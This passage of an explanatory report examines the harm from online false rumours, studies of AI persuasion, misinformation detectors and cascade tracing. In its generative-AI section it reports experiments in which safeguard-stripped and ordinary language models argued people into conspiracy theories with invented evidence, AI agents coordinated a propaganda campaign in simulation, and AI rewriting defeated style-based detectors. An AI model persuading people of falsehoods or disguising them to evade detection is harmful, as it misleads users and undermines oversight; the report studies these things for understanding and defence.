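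Small effects can matter if enough people see the content. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Allen, Watts and Rand tried to measure this for Facebook during the first three months of the US vaccine rollout. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured each headline's effect on the intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and a language-processing program to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links on Facebook, and multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link.

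Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were the most persuasive per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, unflagged posts that cast doubt on the vaccine together lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, 46 times the estimate of 0.05 points for flagged posts. One headline from a respected news organisation, about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline in a feed never open the article.

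This finding counts against the idea that outright falsehoods are the main problem. The headline about the doctor was misleading, but it reported a real death. Some of the other unflagged posts may have been fair reports of rare side effects, in which case misinformation doesn't account for all of the 2.28 points. The 46-fold gap might also have been smaller if Facebook had not demoted posts rated false.

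MIT Sloan also reports an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. This relies on the strong assumptions that a headline has the same effect in a feed as in a survey, and that the effect lasts from reading until the vaccination appointment, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the plausible harm.

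### Cases of violence and refused vaccines

Some false rumours have come shortly before serious harm. In July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in northern England, murdering three girls and injuring ten other people. Police arrested him, but reporting restrictions stopped the press from naming him because of his age. Full Fact (2024), a British fact-checking charity, describes how an invented name, "Ali Al-Shakati", spread quickly online with claims that he was a Muslim or had recently arrived by small boat. Merseyside Police said the name was wrong. Riots followed in Merseyside and across the country.

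*What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* (Manzi and Rose, 2025) argues that the platforms' failure to curb the false story "may have significantly contributed" to the violence. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, went a little further. PoliticsHome quotes him as saying that "dangerous fictions" about the killer helped to spark the unrest. They are probably right, since rioters in Southport attacked a mosque, a target that fits the rumour. But the murder of three children would have caused fury whatever people believed about the killer, hostility to Muslims predated the rumour, and we can't observe what would have happened after the same crime if the false name had never appeared.

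In July 2018 two children in Samoa died after receiving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because nurses had mistakenly mixed it with a muscle relaxant instead of water. Local opponents of vaccination became more active on Facebook and urged parents to refuse it. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland*, which recounts the case, reports that measles vaccination coverage fell to 31%. A measles outbreak that began in September 2019 caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in the country of 200,000 people.

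The claim that the vaccine itself was dangerous was false, but the two deaths were real and could have frightened parents who never saw a Facebook post. The government had also suspended the vaccine for months after those deaths, which lowered coverage regardless of what parents believed. The Facebook campaign probably made things worse, but nobody can say how many of the 83 deaths it caused.

In April 2019 a mob in Peshawar, Pakistan, claimed that the polio vaccine had harmed children. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy and Perceptions of the Community about Polio in High-Risk Areas*, the story received enormous coverage on social and electronic media and halted the national vaccination campaign. *Exploring Knowledge and Perceptions of Polio Disease and Its Immunization* reports 12 polio cases in Pakistan in 2018, 147 in 2019 and 84 in 2020. The timing suggests that the story may have contributed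 to the rise, but some of the 2019 cases will have occurred before April, and broadcasters spread the story as well as social networks.

All three cases support the premise that false beliefs can change conduct, and in Samoa and Pakistan people did exactly what the rumour recommended. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people remember the rumours that came before a riot or an epidemic, and nobody keeps a list of equally alarming ones that were followed by neither.

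### Are social networks a cause or only a channel?

If social networks make people believe false rumours, people who use them more should become worse at telling true claims from false ones. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tested this by surveying two groups of Americans, one five times around the 2020 presidential election and the other seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic, between December 2020 and June 2021. Before each survey, they looked for news stories with high engagement on social media and turned the central claims of some of them into short statements, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from definitely true to definitely false.

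The researchers used these ratings to calculate each person's sensitivity, the ability to tell true statements from false ones. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the person got everything backwards. Including true statements matters because somebody who disbelieves everything would do very well on a list of only falsehoods, but would score just 0.5 here.

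Many earlier studies asked people how much they used social media, which people report inaccurately. Li and colleagues asked too, but also had tracking data from the phones and computers of 624 people in the election group and 1,010 in the pandemic group. Their statistical model compared people with one another and each person with themselves at other times. If a woman spent twice as long on Facebook in October as in September, the researchers could check whether she had become worse at telling true claims from false ones, without her education or politics confusing the result.

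The average score was about 0.75 in both groups, and the tracking data showed no significant link between sensitivity and the use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. The only significant links were with self-reported use. People who reported using YouTube more, and in the pandemic group also those who reported using Twitter more, were very slightly better at telling true from false. Since these links did not appear in the tracking data, the researchers suspect that they reflect errors in what people reported.

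This is strong evidence against a large, general effect. But it covers only the United States in 2020 and 2021, when journalists and platforms were paying unusual attention to false claims, and the tracked participants were volunteers. Time on a platform is also a crude measure of exposure, because an hour of cookery videos counts the same as an hour of vaccine rumours.

Other studies have found small effects in both directions. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans, but had no overall effect on beliefs about the issues in the 2016 campaign. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform give better evidence of cause because the people who leave are chosen at random. Li and colleagues describe two of them.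 In 2018, people who gave up Facebook for a month had less accurate political knowledge afterwards. In 2020, people who gave it up knew less about current events but were better at telling true claims from false ones, and believed three false claims slightly less. Facebook therefore appears to have given users a few false beliefs in 2020 while also improving their knowledge of current events.

#### The reply: averages can hide rare or collective harm

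False rumours could still be dangerous even if all of these results are correct. Suppose a rumour brings 300 residents of a city of 300,000 onto the streets, where they burn down a hotel. A survey of 1,000 residents would include about one rioter, so the average score for telling truth from falsehood would not noticeably change.

Harm can also depend on where the believers live. If a country's vaccination coverage falls from 95% to 93%, and the whole fall takes place in one district with a tenth of the country's children, coverage in that district drops from 95% to 75%. That is low enough for measles to spread, and the children who catch it may have parents who have never used Facebook.

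That last detail shows a weakness in any comparison between heavy and light users. A rumour that starts on a social network can also affect light users through neighbours, television or the closure of a clinic. If it harms both groups equally, the comparison will show no effect. The experiments in which people leave Facebook have the same weakness, since those who leave still live among people who stayed.

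Li and colleagues accept part of this, writing that effects might exist in small groups of users or on platforms with looser moderation, such as Truth Social, the network owned by Donald Trump's media company. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) reports that the more often Truth Social users had encountered a particular rumour about the 2024 election, the more likely they were to have reshared it, with no sign of levelling off. The paper treats this as evidence that repetition drives sharing. But users who encounter a rumour ten times follow many people who post such rumours and were probably sympathetic from the start, so the same pattern could appear even if repetition had no effect.

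The null results are averages, so they are compatible with serious harm, but that doesn't show that harm occurred. Evidence of harm has to come from cases such as Southport and Samoa, which have no comparison group. The most reasonable reading is that using the big platforms in 2020 and 2021 had little effect on most Americans' ability to tell true from false, and that a false rumour can occasionally turn an already tense situation into a disaster. Social networks probably deserve some of the blame in those situations because they spread rumours quickly, but nobody knows how much.

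### Does generative AI make it worse?

Generative AI could add to the harm by persuading people more effectively, producing more false material, or running accounts that pass for people. The best evidence is about persuasion.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated it from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), discussed it with a language model, and then rated it again. The researchers had secretly told the model to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking program classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

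The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards. Arguing against a conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by 12.1 points on average, and arguing for it increased belief by 13.6. The difference was small enough to be chance, so the truth had no clear advantage when the model was allowed to make false claims. Participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

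The results differed in favour of the truth in that 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation rebutting the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its original level.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it started setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. It still misled some people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, much as the headline about the doctor did.

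The fourth experiment compared four newer, unaltered models. The researchers allowed all of them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
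| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and talked people out of the theory, which shows that a very capable model can refuse this kind of work. Of the three models that followed the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and changed people's beliefs the most, so a model can mislead people without constantly stating falsehoods. Companies have since replaced all four models, and their successors may behave differently.

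In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it publicly. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After a model argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither statistically significant, and by about 4 with Gemini. Yet these models had changed private beliefs about equally in both directions.

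Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot could convince many people of a false rumour without making them spread it, and any simulation in which every convinced user reshares would exaggerate the danger. But participants in this experiment only wrote mock posts and stated their intentions, and they knew that researchers would read both. They also began unsure, so the results may not apply to committed believers, and a long conversation about a theory they had chosen is very different from a glance at a stranger's post.

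### AI-written rumours and AI-run accounts

AI-made falsehoods circulate widely. In the European sample from October 2025, Science Feedback found that AI had generated 24% of the false or misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. Health was the largest category, and included videos of AI-generated figures posing as doctors. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated posts carried a visible label.

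It is less clear that AI has increased the total number of falsehoods. If a man who used to film himself selling a fake cure now makes the video with AI, the share of falsehoods made with AI rises but the total stays the same. The proportion of false posts on TikTok rose between the two 2025 measurements, but the first did not record which posts were AI-made, so the rise may have other causes.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assesses the possible consequences of 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. The assessors thought that 46 of them (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. The charity acknowledges that the items are not a representative sample. The ratings also cover only potential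 harm, so they do not show whether anybody acted on the items.

There is even less evidence on AI-run accounts. Schroeder, Rand and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that large groups of such accounts could run influence campaigns of unprecedented scale and precision. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents coordinated a campaign without human direction. But the network was a simulation modelled on X, and all 50 of its members were AI agents, so the experiment did not test whether real users would have believed the campaign.

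Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, shows how such accounts behave outside the laboratory. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* covers almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments there. Negative posts drew many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but most of those replies were neutral, and there was little evidence that negativity spread from day to day. This is mildly reassuring about AI agents talking among themselves, but the paper measures sentiment, and agents can also spread false claims in neutral posts.

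AI accounts might also speed up a rumour by being easier to persuade than people. Feng, Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest studied this in a paper published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026 and described in the Russian newspaper Век's report *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026). They gave five language models the same choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments, one about support for energy policies (277 people) and one about switching to a new messaging app (284 people). Each choice came with information about what other people had done, such as how many acquaintances already used the app.

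The models generally had lower adoption thresholds than people, meaning that they took up a behaviour after seeing fewer others do so. For example, if a person with ten friends switches apps once four of them have, a model might switch after two. The researchers then put these thresholds into a simulation on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, and ran 155,520 variants with different proportions of AI agents. The new behaviour spread further in networks with more agents, and even a fairly small proportion of agents increased the spread.

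*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in *Science Advances* in which AI agents adopted the popular opinion without being told to. Two follow-up papers suggest that the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues did not put any AI accounts into a real community, and neither of their tasks involved a rumour. It is sensible to choose an app because one's friends use it, since the app is useless without them, but friends' belief in a poisoned reservoir is not a good reason to share it. Easily persuaded accounts would also not always favour the false side. An agent that passes on a warning after seeing it twice may be just as quick to pass on the water company's laboratory results if enough of the accounts around it have already done so.

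## Detection: deciding which posts carry a false rumour

People use "detection" for three separate tasks: noticing a claim, matching posts to it and judging whether it is true. A program can be good at one and useless at another. By nine o'clock on the morning of the Tarnley rumour, a program could have flagged that far more people than usual were posting about tap water. It could then have gathered the posts that made the same claim, including the parent's retyped warning and the filter firm's copy, and left out a joke about brown bathwater. But it couldn't have determined whether anything had got into the reservoir, because the water company didn't publish its results until half past three.

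Software usually flags a suspect claim because other users doubt it. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) lists comments expressing disbelief, reports of false news and a page's record of sharing misinformation among the signals Facebook has used. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* describes a public tracker of the posts on X where the most people have asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true.

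However, doubt about a post doesn't reliably show that the post is false. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a sample of these questions from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true.

Matching lets one fact-check deal with thousands of posts, but small differences in wording can change the answer. Snopes rated as true the claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 2021, while PolitiFact checked a claim that only one person did. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 57 such near-matches when they compared the two sites. A program that looks for similar sentences could easily attach the wrong verdict. Often there is nothing to match. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) compared 5,054 sentences from political speeches and similar events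 with 16,663 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and those claims could settle only 125 of the sentences. (Many of the others probably contained nothing to check.)

### Who decides what is false?

A program that detects false rumours must be trained on examples that people have already labelled, and its reported accuracy only measures how often its output matches those labels. Many datasets take their labels from professional fact-checkers, and studies differ widely on how often fact-checkers agree with one another.

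Lee and colleagues found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The sites gave the same rating to 70% of them. Among the rest, the researchers found only one real contradiction and attributed the other differences to rating scales, emphasis, timing or the exact claim checked. Allen and colleagues found much less agreement when they hired three fact-checkers to research 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged. All three chose the same label (true, misleading, false or "can't tell") for only 49% of the articles, and their ratings of the articles' accuracy agreed less on politics than on other subjects. Fact-checking organisations probably prefer claims they can settle, whereas Facebook's software also flags many that are debatable.

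Fact-checkers also leave many claims unchecked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, searched for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections and found them for 63, or 47%. Fact-checkers had covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting. A detector trained on published fact-checks would therefore have few examples of the second kind to learn from. It would also have few true claims of any kind, because only 8% of the verdicts that Wack and Warren counted from 39 organisations were "true". If researchers make up the shortage of true claims with ordinary news, the detector may learn only to distinguish news reports from disputed claims.

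Rating whole websites takes much less work than checking individual claims. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 sites. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the experts broadly agree about which sites are better. The choice of set still matters, because 80% of the sites in one set score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 29% in another. This is partly because the two sets cover different sites.

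Source ratings miss most of what people post. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) reports that 8.7% of posts on that network contained a link, and that the rating company NewsGuard had scored the linked sites in 16% of those posts. That is about 1.4% of all posts, and Dana's warning would not have been among them. *False memories to fake news* (2026) objects that the method also treats everything an unreliable site publishes as untrue. Trusting everything a respected news organisation publishes is just as serious an error, and a source rating would have passed the headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination for that reason.

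Crowds can judge individual articles fairly cheaply. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate articles from the headline and opening lines. With 26 ratings per article from a politically balanced group that also saw the publisher, the crowd scored a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and below 80% for the rest. A crowd that reads only headlines is also unlikely to spot an accurate statement that leaves out something important.

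Coverage is again a problem when volunteers choose which posts to check. Wack and Warren found that contributors to Community Notes had written nothing about 84% of the posts that people had asked Grok to check. When several contributors write about the same post, they agree with the majority verdict 83% of the time on average, according to *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023). With only two possible verdicts, this figure can't fall below 50%, so 83% is weaker agreement than it sounds.

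Language models can label a post within seconds. Wack and Warren report that, in a study by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of that study, found that Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts they had both judged.

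Some of a model's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels. In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, experts had called it true that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims and asked them for the rating PolitiFact had given each one on its six-step scale. Most models did poorly, and searching the web helped only moderately. Giving them summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised their macro F1, a score that averages performance across the six labels, by 233%. But those summaries largely contain the answer, so the improvement shows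 that models are good at matching a claim to an existing fact-check rather than at judging a new claim.

Newer chatbots did "surprisingly well" on questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). But all 30 questions were based on false stories, so a chatbot that rejected every story would also have done well.

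### What automatic detectors look at

Most automatic detectors are classifiers. A classifier uses labelled posts to find features that separate the false ones from the rest, then gives each new post a probability of being false. If the probability passes a threshold, the detector flags the post.

Text-based detectors classify a post by its wording. Many use BERT, an older language model, to turn the post into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and style, then learn from examples which patterns of numbers go with false posts. They don't need to check the claim against any source, so if the false examples mention secret cures more often than the true ones do, such a mention becomes a clue that a post is false, whether or not the cure works.

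Other users' reactions can provide information missing from the post itself, for example when someone replies that a photograph is ten years old. Such replies are scarce. In *Ahead of the Spread*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) filtered the comments in three news datasets and found that only about 2% to 6% offered any interpretation or attempt at verification.

Other detectors classify a post by how it spreads. A graph neural network repeatedly combines the data on each account or post in the cascade with the data on its neighbours to summarise the whole cascade. One such detector, BiGCN, does this both outwards from the original post and back towards it.

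These detectors use text and facts about users as well as the shape of a cascade, so Juul and Ugander's finding that true and false cascades of equal size have almost the same shape doesn't rule this method out. UPFD, for example, uses the sharers' earlier posts, so it may be learning which people tend to share false stories. That can be useful, but it would also make UPFD more likely to flag an accurate post as false if it appealed to the same people.

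### New events, new platforms and AI-written text

*Dissecting the infodemic* (Hussna, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reviews 87 studies of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter and describes several detectors with a reported accuracy of almost 98%. It also warns of small training sets and overfitting, in which a program learns quirks of its examples that don't hold elsewhere.

Rumours about a new event are harder to detect because they involve names and subjects that were missing from the training data. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) trained detectors on rumours from before the pandemic and tested them on rumours about COVID-19. Its system, which pairs a language model with a small program that decides when enough posts have arrived, performed better than earlier detectors.

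*FactGuard* (2025) presents a method that is meant to make a detector less dependent on the style and topic of its training examples. In one test, the full program correctly labelled a gossip item about the singer Rihanna as fake, while a version without the component meant to reduce this dependence labelled it as real. The full program's confidence was only 58%, which is too low to justify removing a post.

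There is less evidence about how well detectors work on new platforms. Gu and colleagues report good results on American news and on the Chinese network Weibo, but they trained the detector separately on each collection, so their results don't show how the American version would do on Weibo. Platforms also remove posts that could be used to train detectors. *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) found that the original posts were still online for only 84 of 500 rumours that Weibo users had reported. Training data collected after such removals may lack the posts that moderators found easiest to judge false.

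AI-written text weakens any detector that relies on style. A language model could turn Dana's "Something's got in. Don't drink it" into a calm notice that reads like one from the water company, and a detector that treats alarmed wording as a sign of falsehood would probably miss it. Gu and colleagues describe such rewriting as a known way to defeat style-based detectors. Two of the systems they tested, SheepDog and AdStyle, train on articles that a language model has rewritten in different styles, and were right about 84% to 92% of the time. Those tests used the original articles, so they show that the extra training does little harm on ordinary text, but they don't measure how well it works against deliberate disguise. Looking for signs of AI wouldn't solve the problem, because many people use AI to tidy up true posts.

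### When only one post in a hundred is false

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are false. Its detector flags 90% of the false posts and 5% of the rest. That makes 9,000 false posts and 49,500 others, so only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged posts are false.

In general, if *b* is the share of posts that are false, *c* the share of false posts that the detector catches and *a* the share of other posts that it flags by mistake, then

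$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{cb}{cb+a(1-b)}=\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.15$$

Researchers usually test detectors on collections with far more false items than this. The table shows the same detector applied to the three collections Gu and colleagues used.

| Posts or articles | Share that are false | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
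| The platform in the example | 1% | 15% |
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 23% | 84% |
| PolitiFact (political news) | 53% | 95% |
| Weibo | 59% | 96% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because this detector classifies 95% of the platform's posts correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly.

Nobody knows the real share of false posts. Li and Gao traced 0.82% of their records to low-credibility sources, so 1% is a reasonable figure for an example, but they could not label about 98% of the records.

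If the platform automatically removed every post the detector flagged, it would delete 9,000 false posts and 49,500 that were not false, and it would leave 1,000 false ones up. That is hard to defend, but the same detector could still be very useful for choosing which posts people should check. At five minutes a post, reviewing the flagged posts would take 4,875 hours, compared with more than 83,000 for the full million.

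A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more false posts. If the detector caught only 30% of false posts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, three-quarters of its 3,990 flags would be correct, but it would miss 7,000 false posts. The platform could also restrict the detector to subjects where falsehoods are common. In Science Feedback's sample of TikTok posts on five such subjects, about 25% were false or misleading, and at that rate about 86% of the original detector's flags would be correct. This optimistically assumes that its error rates would stay the same, even though a true post about vaccines resembles a vaccine rumour much more than a cookery video does.

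### Early or accurate?

A verdict is most useful before a rumour has spread, when there is the least evidence to base it on. Wack and colleagues found that in the 2022 midterms, the median fact-check came four days after a rumour first appeared, and that on average 79% of the posts about a rumour had gone out before the fact-check. Community Notes were quicker in early 2026. When a post eventually received a note, the median delay was 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds.

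A chatbot may give a fast answer about a rumour before anyone has published the facts. The charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about false stories before and after publishing its own articles on them. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models later used Full Fact's article to say correctly that some pictures of the Earth were AI-generated, but two other Gemini models continued to give wrong information.

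Waiting helps detectors that rely on how posts spread. Gu and colleagues measured the accuracy of several detectors on political news when given none, the first 10% or the first 30% of the real reshares and other interactions.

| Detector | Nothing | First 10% | First 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN (spread) | cannot run | 66.1% | 77.7% |
| UPFD (text, spread and users' past posts) | cannot run | 86.0% | 88.6% |
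| L-Defense (text and a language model) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| AVOID (text and simulated spread) | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

BiGCN gains more than 11 points from the extra data but still does worse than a program that doesn't wait for it. The test is also easier for spread-based detectors than real use would be, because nobody can tell while a rumour is spreading whether they have seen 10% of its cascade or 90%.

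### Acting out the spread in advance

AVOID, the last system in the table, is Gu and colleagues' own, published in January 2026. It is designed to provide evidence about a story's spread before the story has spread. A BERT classifier first classifies the article, and if the classifier's confidence is high, the system keeps that result. Otherwise, the system simulates an audience of language-model agents, which are artificial users whose reactions are generated by DeepSeek-V3.

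The researchers based the agents' personas on real comments in the training data. They grouped articles by topic and the comments on each topic by viewpoint, then had the language model describe the kind of person who would write each group of comments. If a comment written from that description differed too much from the real ones, the model revised the description.

Most agents are "diffusers", who can view, like, comment on or forward an article. A few "verifiers", modelled on influential users who cite evidence, can also look up facts and issue warnings. The simulation runs on a copy of part of a real social network. A few randomly chosen agents receive the article first, and every reaction adds to an artificial cascade. A final classifier uses this cascade and the article's text to predict whether the article is false.

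| Collection | Articles or posts | BERT alone | Best rival | AVOID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 741 | 80.1% | 92.6% | 96.0% |
| GossipCop | 10,350 | 82.8% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| Weibo | 4,707 | 86.3% | 91.8% | 93.6% |

The percentages are the share of verdicts that were correct. AVOID scored highest on all three collections, but by small margins. The researchers kept a fifth of each collection for testing. For PolitiFact that was about 148 articles, so a lead of 3.4 percentage points is about five articles. On GossipCop, a program that called every story real would be right 77% of the time.

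The simulated audience's contribution is also unclear. The agents have no information about how real people will respond to the article, so any new information must come from the language model, the personas or the verifiers' fact-checking tools. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the verifiers. The articles are years older than DeepSeek-V3, so the agents might have found some of the verdicts online or learned them in training, which would be impossible with an hour-old rumour. A fair test would use claims that appeared after the model's training and that no one had yet checked.

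The simulated cascades resembled real ones on average. For PolitiFact stories, mean structural virality was 2.81 in the real cascades and 2.93 in the simulated ones. But the simulation greatly underestimated the spread of a story alleging an Obama-led coup, secret tunnel meetings and a plot to reduce the population. The real story spread widely, while only a handful of agents took part in the simulation. Gu and colleagues suggest that the story was too implausible for the agents to pass on, and that DeepSeek's safety training may also have made them less likely to spread it. Such low sharing could help a detector identify false stories, but it is a serious fault when predicting how far a rumour will travel, because the agents were least likely to share the kind of story that some people share eagerly.

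## Tracing: who passed a rumour to whom, and where it began

Comparing a simulated cascade with a real one, as Gu and colleagues did, requires knowing the shape of the real one, which researchers outside the platforms nearly always have to estimate. In Tarnley, Lucy saw the warning because Imran had reshared it, but the platform recorded her reshare as coming from Dana, the original poster. X, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads typically credit every reshare to the original poster, while Facebook and Instagram give outsiders only total counts. The real routes are therefore difficult to recover, which DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) call the cascade inference problem in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*.

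As a shortcut, early studies of Twitter looked for "RT @name" in the text of a retweet and assumed that the retweeter had read the post on that person's account. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, describe this assumption as mostly inaccurate. Vosoughi and colleagues used time-inferred diffusion, which relies on follower lists and the times of posts. For example, Ana writes a post, Ben reshares it, and Carla reshares it later. If Carla follows Ben but not Ana, the method assumes that she saw the post through Ben.

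That assumption was better when feeds showed only posts from accounts the user followed. DeVerna and colleagues cite figures showing that at least half of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user does not follow, and that friends' posts take up only 7% of the time people spend on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. Carla may also have found the post through a search, or because a colleague mentioned it.

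Even with a platform's own records, it can be unclear who passed a post to whom. Suppose Carla clicks on Ben's reshare, which takes her to Ana's original, and presses the share button there. Some researchers at Facebook would have linked her to Ben, because she found the post through him. González-Bailón and colleagues would have linked her to Ana, because she pressed the button on Ana's post. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different cascades from the same clicks.

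### A probability for every possible parent

The "parent" of a reshare is the account whose post led to it. DeVerna and colleagues' method, Probabilistic Diffusion Inference, gives each account that posted or reshared the message earlier a probability of being the parent. It then draws one parent at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this for every reshare to build a complete cascade. Running the method again produces another possible cascade, so researchers can see how much their results vary.

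The probabilities depend on two assumptions. One is that people are more likely to have seen the post through an account with many followers. If *F*(*u*) is the number of followers of user *u*, the probability that user *j* is the parent of user *i* is *j*'s share of all the followers of the possible parents:

$$p^{F}_{ij}=\frac{F(u_j)}{\sum_k F(u_k)}$$

The other assumption is that people tend to reshare something soon after it appears. If Δ is the number of seconds between the possible parent's post and the reshare, its weight is

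$$P(\Delta)=\frac{\alpha-1}{\Delta_{\min}}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where Δ<sub>min</sub> is one second and a higher α favours recent posts more strongly. Dividing each weight by the total for all possible parents gives a probability:

$$p^{T}_{ij}=\frac{P(\Delta_{ij})}{\sum_k P(\Delta_{ik})}$$

The constants at the front cancel in that division, so only the ratio of the delays and the value of α matter. A mixing parameter γ, between 0 and 1, then combines the two probabilities:

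$$p_{ij}=\gamma\,p^{F}_{ij}+(1-\gamma)\,p^{T}_{ij}$$

Suppose Ana, who has 900 followers, posts a rumour. Ben, who has 100, reshares it 90 seconds later, and Carla reshares it 10 seconds after Ben, which is 100 seconds after Ana. With α = 2, Ben's recency weight is 100 times Ana's, because his post is a tenth as old as hers when Carla reshares the rumour.

| | Ana (original poster) | Ben (resharer) |
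|---|---|---|
| Followers | 900 | 100 |
| Seconds before Carla's reshare | 100 | 10 |
| Probability from followers | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability from recency | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Combined, γ = 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Combined, γ = 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Combined, γ = 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Ben is the likely parent at γ = 0.25 and Ana at γ = 0.75, and the researcher cannot determine from the data which γ is right. The value of α matters much less here. Lowering it to 1.1 reduces Ben's probability at γ = 0.25 only from 0.77 to 0.72.

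### How much the choice matters

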